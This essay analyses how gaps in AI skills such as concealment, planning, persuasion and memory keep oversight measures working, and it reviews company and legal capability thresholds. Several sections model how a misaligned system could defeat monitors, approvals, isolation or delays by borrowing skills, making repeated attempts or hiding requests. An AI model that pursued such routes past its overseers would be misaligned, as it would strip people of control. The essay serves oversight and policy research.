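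A system's weakness at concealment mainly protects monitoring. Weak judgment protects any restraint that takes a long and careful plan to defeat, but not one that a system could defeat in an afternoon. If the safety claim depends on weak concealment, a company should focus on testing whether its monitors still catch models that try to hide things. If it depends on weak judgment, the company should watch for models that can manage long projects without help, even if their hacking scores have stopped rising.

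In both cases, overseers need an upper limit on the missing skill, but tests are better at finding lower limits. Solving a hard task shows that a model has at least the skill the task requires, but a model that fails might succeed with better instructions or more attempts. METR did not have enough hard tasks to find an upper limit for Mythos 5, so it had to rely partly on the general trend in AI progress and on what Anthropic told it.

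A claim that depends on a missing skill can also go out of date quickly. METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI could take over research and development, are an example. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models. It thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such work in key fields. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

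Suppose that every known route requires a planning score of at least 2, and that a company's best model scores 1.6. If planning improves by 1 point a year, the company will have a model that scores 2 in less than five months. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so a claim that the company's models fall short could be true when published and false before the next report. The company would do better to state the shortfall and the rate of improvement together, and to specify in advance which test result would invalidate the claim.

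Few safety claims are that specific. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of one of the 2026 incidents, complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to limit the risk confidently even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. Naming the missing skill would give outsiders something definite to test, though it would not remove that uncertainty.

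## Will the weak skills catch up, or can strong ones stand in for them?

A claim that an AI system is safe because it lacks some skill holds only until the system acquires that skill or finds a substitute for it. Either could happen quickly. Some skills are missing only because nobody has trained the system in them or given it the information it needs, and a system can often use a tool for tasks it does badly on its own.

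### Why are AI skills uneven?

Much of the unevenness comes from reinforcement learning, which works best where answers are easy to check. Coding suits it because running a program quickly shows whether it works. Toner's contrasting examples are business strategy, where results may take years to arrive, and choosing summer camps for two or three children. Choosing camps is not intellectually demanding, but it is hard to write a program that scores the plan.

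The results so far fit this explanation. Epoch AI traced the recent acceleration in AI progress to reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the instructions were very precise. But many of the companies' customers also want software, so this evidence can't separate the effect of ease of checking from the effect of demand.

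Developers' choices matter as well. Anthropic's focus on coding is one likely reason for Claude's unusual profile. Mollick argues in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that companies work hardest on whatever is holding their models back, and that mathematics improved rapidly once it became an obvious obstacle. But mathematics is also easy to check, which could also explain the improvement.

Persuasion is a better test case. No program can tell for certain whether a message will change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a second model to predict the effect, and their persuasion models improved. A skill may therefore be hard to check only until someone builds a way to check it.

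Some work depends on information that is hard to give to a model. Toner describes a colleague who manages the finances of their research centre at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several clumsy computer portals and know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. A programmer's code, by contrast, is text that anyone can paste into a model.

This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a weakness could disappear without new training. If the university gave an AI agent access to the portals, documents and years of email, the agent might do much better the next day. Overseers have more control over this kind of weakness than over most others because they decide what a system can read.

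Toner's other causes are physical work and opponents. Plenty of people may try to trick an AI system that answers messages from strangers, while nobody is trying to trick one that helps a chemist. Opponents also matter when people try to restrain AI systems. A system trying to escape has overseers working against it, and an AI monitor may have to watch a system that is trying to fool it.

### Will the unevenness last?

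Toner thinks the unevenness may last, because its causes will not all go away at the same speed. She points out that in 2025 AI could already build a relationship with one person by text. But she expects it will be a long time before AI can match an experienced executive at running a video call full of people with conflicting interests, whose trust the executive may have spent years earning. Both tasks require social skill, and neither requires a body. The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested something much closer to building a relationship by text.

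Toner also describes a laboratory in Germany where her husband, a chemist, could ask a senior scientist for advice. The advice drew on 40 or 50 years of building equipment and finding out why it didn't work. She doubts that an AI system without that experience would do well at giving such advice, even though it is in theory a purely mental task that could be done by telephone.

The opposing view is that a sufficiently advanced system would learn to overcome its weaknesses. Toner often hears a version of this from people who expect those weaknesses to last only until AI can automate AI research. Her clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and continues in a straight line to an automated AI researcher. She says these people might be right.

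Their best argument is probably that people also lack automatic checks. An executive learns business strategy from a few dozen decisions, whose results are slow and confusing, and from what other people say and write. If AI systems could learn as much from as little, most of Toner's causes would matter little. The disagreement depends on whether researchers will find a way for AI to learn from scarce feedback, or whether new skills will keep requiring thousands of scored attempts.

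A drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo shows AI remaining uneven but improving so fast that even its weakest skills pass the human level, in which case strong skills would not need to stand in for weak ones. Mollick, who discusses the drawing, objects that some weaknesses may barely improve. His main example, from December 2025, is memory. Language models did not permanently learn new tasks from experience, and a group of scientists who mapped AI abilities found rapid gains in reading, mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory.

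These views make different predictions about the spread between skills. Suppose that a system's hacking score is 3 and its planning score is −1, where 0 is the level of a typical overseer, and that hacking rises by 1 a year. Planning could then develop in several ways (all the numbers are invented):

| Forecast | Planning now | After one year | After two years | Spread after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
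| All skills rise together (Pueyo) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak skills barely move (Mollick on memory) | −1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 5.8 |
| The system learns its way out | −1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

A restraint that fails when planning reaches 1 would fail after two years on Pueyo's forecast, even though the spread is as wide as before. It would survive if planning barely improved, and it would fail within the first year if the system learned to plan at that level by then. Lasting jaggedness therefore doesn't protect a restraint unless the weak skill also stays below the level needed to defeat it.

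The forecasts also imply different plans. Toner argues that if progress were even, it might make sense to wait for better AI before using it heavily for safety research or defence against hackers. If progress is jagged, people should push those uses now, because the skills they require may otherwise lag behind.

### Does skill at AI research buy the rest?

Bostrom claims that a system good at AI research could build any skill it lacks. This requires AI to speed up AI research, and the faster research to produce the missing skills. The best evidence on the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

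METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

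| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most other ways of analysing the index fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

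METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving, an analysis of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but said readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

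The assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, at least when people direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The assessment is much weaker evidence that the faster research improves every skill. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. Two weeks later, METR's own judgment tasks showed that models still did badly at some messy work.

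Faster research could make an AI's skill profile more uneven for a while. Suppose that improving a skill takes six months of research, followed by a year of waiting to learn whether the improvement worked. If research becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 18 months to 12.6. A skill that a computer can check at once has no such wait, so its time falls from six months to 0.6. The slow skill then takes 21 times as long to improve as the fast one, up from three times as long.

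Better research might also shorten the wait, for instance through a model that predicts the results, like the one the persuasion researchers built. But predictions have to be accurate to be useful for training, and checking their accuracy requires collecting real results.

Some readers of METR's assessment expect the acceleration to feed on itself. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument is that better models will speed up researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found no clear bottlenecks, while regretting that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

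These extrapolations treat capability as a single quantity. They may well describe how fast the index will rise, and anyone who relies on an AI system being weak at a checkable skill should take them seriously. But they can't be used to predict when a system will become good at concealment or at judging what its overseers will notice, because the index hardly measures either skill. These skills could lag for years and then improve quickly if AI research produced a method of learning from scarce feedback.

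### Borrowing a skill instead of learning it

An AI system doesn't need a skill if it can get the same result with other skills or outside help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes a harmless example of both. The company's general-purpose models use reasoning and code to design proteins, a task usually left to specialised biology models. In one case, the model proposed ways two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to search for shapes and building blocks that would support them.

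In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequence of building blocks for each shape and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a 19% success rate. In a computer-scored test of a different design task, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

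GPT-6.2's general skills replaced a good part of the specialised skill, and specialised tools filled the remaining gap. A test of GPT-6.2 without those tools would have given a poor idea of what it could do with them. The same applies to judging restraints. In the route model, we can replace the system's own score $s_k$ on each skill with

$$\tilde{s}_k = \max(s_k,\ h_k)$$

where $h_k$ is the score of the best helper the system can reach and direct. System X from the earlier example can't carry out a plan that requires a score of 1 on each skill, because it is too weak at persuasion and planning. With one helper that scores 2 at persuasion and another that scores 1.2 at planning, it can, although its own scores have not changed.

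The formula assumes that a helper's skill is fully available, which is optimistic from the system's point of view. Software research shows how incomplete such a substitution can be. In July, METR (2026) published a note in which its researcher Thomas Kwa asked how much Anthropic's researchers gain from producing eight times as much code as before. (Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.)

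Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that AI makes it eight times faster. If every study needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, a study now takes 1/2 + 1/16 of the old time, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.78. Even instant coding couldn't raise this above 2. Kwa instead uses a standard formula from economics, in which extra code can partly replace other work:

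$$\text{gain in research} = M^{\beta}$$

Here $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that coding used to take. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83, and the speedup has no upper limit as $M$ grows.

Which case is more accurate depends on whether more code can make up for less thought. According to a comment on Kwa's note, if research needed code and thought in fixed proportions, researchers would produce at most twice as much code, not eight times as much. So either some substitution is happening or much of the extra code is wasted. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Running more experiments can partly make up for not knowing which ones to run, though they may still find nothing.

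An AI system trying to defeat a restraint could likewise make many attempts instead of relying on judgment, but only while its failures had no consequences. This is much harder when overseers investigate every failed attempt.

Computing power limits the gains too. Cotra estimates that researchers may need to work about ten times faster for Anthropic's overall progress to double, partly because they still need computers to run their experiments and partly because they use up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If these figures are roughly right, a large speed-up in researchers' work produces a much smaller speed-up in overall progress.

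A system can also fail to look for help because it doesn't know it needs any. Toner describes a Google Gemini model that tried to sell merchandise online in 2025. It reported that the button for publishing its shop was broken, but it was failing to click on it. Newer models use computers far better, but in Mollick's tests even Fable 5.2 often overlooked its own mistakes.

Concealment may be the hardest skill for an AI system to get from others, because each person it hired for a secret plan could become suspicious and report it, and each request to another AI model could leave a record. Getting help with persuasion or planning would carry the same risk of exposure if the system had to explain what the help was for. Overseers can increase that risk by recording the system's requests to outside models and requiring a person's approval before it can spend money or contact strangers.

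### When one weak step holds back many others

A system may excel at nearly every step of a job and still be unable to do it. Mollick's article in One Useful Thing describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The model did in two days what would have taken people about 12 years of work, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email the original researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant an expert still had to be involved.

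Mollick calls such a weak step a bottleneck. When it holds back a whole technology, he calls it a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electrical systems. Fixing a reverse salient can release many abilities at once.

His main example is making slides. AI models had been able to summarise documents intelligently for over a year, but their slides were dull because the models had to build them by writing code. In late 2025, Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw readable text. Google's NotebookLM application could then make each slide as a single picture, in almost any style. Better image generation made the older research and writing skills much more useful.

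A gradual rise in one skill can look like a threshold in overall ability. Suppose that twenty office tasks each require a score of at least 70 in research, writing and drawing. Four successive versions of a model all score 90 in research and writing, but they score 60, 64, 68 and 72 in drawing. The first three versions can do none of the tasks and the fourth can do all twenty, even though the average of the three scores has risen only from 80 to 84.

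A single skill had passed the level that all twenty tasks required, but people who saw only the tasks might conclude that the model had crossed some general threshold. Restraints that all depend on the same weakness could fail together and give the same false impression.

Mollick expects little warning when a bottleneck breaks, and advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. In the invented example, someone who tracked the drawing score would have seen the change coming for three versions. But it is hard to know which score to track. If drawing and memory were both too weak, the strong skills would stay unusable after drawing was fixed, so that fix might look unimportant. They would become usable only when memory improved too.

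Weak memory may limit how well AI systems can defeat restraints. A system that remembered months of work with its overseers might learn which requests they examine closely, keep its explanations consistent, and resume a long plan after an interruption. Better memory could therefore weaken human approval, monitoring and slow review all at once. It would probably help less against network isolation, which a good hacker can defeat by finding a single flaw. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could give the same model a better memory and measure how its success against each restraint changes.

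Fixing one weak step often exposes another. Mollick notes that even if AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, companies would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results, and regulators would still have to review the applications. A much more intelligent system would face the same delays. Overseers can use a similar delay to restrain an AI system by requiring a week's wait before its changes take effect, though this works only if the system can't hack the timer or persuade somebody to waive the rule.

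## How do safety policies and laws set capability thresholds?

AI companies mostly set separate safety thresholds for separate skills, such as hacking or designing weapons, and use them to help decide which precautions a model needs. Laws in the EU and California start from one number, the amount of computation used to train a model. That number is used mainly to determine which models and developers to regulate.

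A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer should take extra precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

### Which skills do the companies track?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model at the High level, and during development of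 a model at the Critical level. In hacking, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

OpenAI's framework sets no separate threshold for loss of control. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists related skills, such as acting independently for long periods and deliberately underperforming in tests, among its research categories, for which the company was still developing tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that hacking is the only category that triggers safeguards against a model's own bad goals. A model that was excellent at concealment but mediocre at hacking would therefore not trigger them.

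OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but removed it in 2025. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a "harmful manipulation" category for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also covers weapons, hacking, AI research and misalignment, where a model has goals its developers did not intend. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* pairs each threshold with an approach to reducing the risk and a recommended level of security. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant threshold,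 Google DeepMind (2025) reviews the argument that the model is safe. For the AI research category, it extended these reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is specifically about hacking or persuasion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave out hacking. He understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice the company has to deal with it.

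| | Persuasion | Hacking | AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Only through the hacking threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, alongside AI research |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. They must plausibly be able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

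After crossing this threshold, Anthropic must regularly report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. At first, that argument may depend mainly on the systems' limited capabilities. Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if competitors don't. The original policy was stricter. According to GovAI, it committed Anthropic to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

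### What can training compute show?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, and counts later rounds of training. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

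A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The EU's presumption would apply to it, but California's law would not.

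Developers usually get less notice before a model reaches a skill threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results that it could not get until it had a capable model.

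Compute is also harder to dispute, because an auditor can check how many chips a company used and for how long. Anthropic had more trouble with an earlier threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company liked.

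Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do because it measures only what went into the model. For example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the older GPT-4o at persuasion. The Llama model had 8 billion parameters, and Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. GPT-4o had taken roughly 50 times as many, about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, so the two models were on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

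Better training methods also make a fixed limit less informative each year. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train today would take about $7 \times 10^{24}$ a year from now, which is below the EU's threshold, and have the same abilities. Training compute also stays the same when a company gives a finished model better tools or more time to reason.

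The EU's law addresses some of these problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. A provider can also argue that a model above the threshold is an exception.

### How the EU code adds separate risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the law. For models with systemic risk, it names four risks that companies must always assess:

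- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, including manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions

Automated AI research is on a longer list of abilities that companies should consider as possible sources of risk, along with long-range planning and evading human oversight, but it is not a fifth risk.

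For each risk, companies define tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They also estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. So in the EU, compute determines which models are presumed to need this scrutiny, and companies must check those models for the four risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, so they must assess manipulation in the EU even though their own frameworks have no threshold for it. The code's definition of manipulation is also unusually relevant to restraints, because the people who approve an AI system's actions may be making high-stakes decisions.

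SB 53 also uses criteria other than compute. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. It does not list persuasion separately. To qualify, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

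### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic used, is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to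 even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and training methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

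The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. A rate of progress can only be measured across a series of models, not by testing a single one.

Acting on expectations has a clear advantage here because confirmation takes time. Suppose a company needs three new models, released four months apart, to confirm that its rate of progress has doubled. By the time it is sure, a year has passed and it has made two years' worth of progress. The same filing includes an admission that Anthropic had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

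The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing some evidence, including forecasts for future models.

Even the observed rate was open to dispute. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. After METR published its own estimate of roughly 2 in November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. The interval in the main analysis, 1.5 to 2.8, was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so deciding whether a company has reached the threshold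 still takes judgment, even though the threshold includes an exact number.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The company's plans at this level include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, thorough tests of its models' goals, and outside review of its risk reports. It commits to delaying development if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It can also pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could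 keep up.

Of Anthropic's four thresholds, this one comes closest to a single number, because it concerns the growth of "aggregate capabilities". Anthropic includes it because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. That is a good reason to speed up work on every restraint, but the trigger doesn't indicate which restraint will fail first. The usual capability indices include almost nothing on persuasion or concealment, so progress on one could double while a model's persuasiveness stayed the same.

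### Dangerous combinations and unlisted skills

Separate thresholds can miss a system that is moderately good at several things. Suppose a company sets a threshold of 2 for each of three abilities: persuasion, hacking and planning. A system that scores 1.5 on all three doesn't reach any of the thresholds, but it could cause harm in a way that requires only 1.5 on each.

Lowering every threshold to 1.5 would catch this system. It would also raise an alarm about a system that scored 1.6 at hacking and 0 at everything else, even though such a system couldn't take that route. A threshold for the combination of skills would avoid these false alarms, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is a rough example. However, ten skills form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so no company could set a sensible threshold for every combination. A company would have to start with the routes it considers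 most plausible and work out which skills they require.

The other objection is that a list covers only the skills somebody thought to include. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months, so the lists depend on more than the evidence. OpenAI also tracks only categories of capability that it can measure. This is reasonable for a rule that people have to apply, but it tends to exclude skills that are hard to test, like concealment.

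Companies can use a rise in general capability as an early warning alongside the separate thresholds. This can help with both problems because nobody has to know in advance which skill or combination of skills will become dangerous. Anthropic already has a rule like this, which requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Similarly, crossing the EU's compute threshold leads to an assessment of several risks.

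The warning should trigger broad testing, including tests of skills that are not on the list. Overseers would still need the separate results to decide whether to strengthen human approval or network isolation. The warning would also miss the small Llama model, whose persuasiveness came from special training. Companies should therefore retest a model after any training that could improve one dangerous skill, even if its general score hasn't changed.
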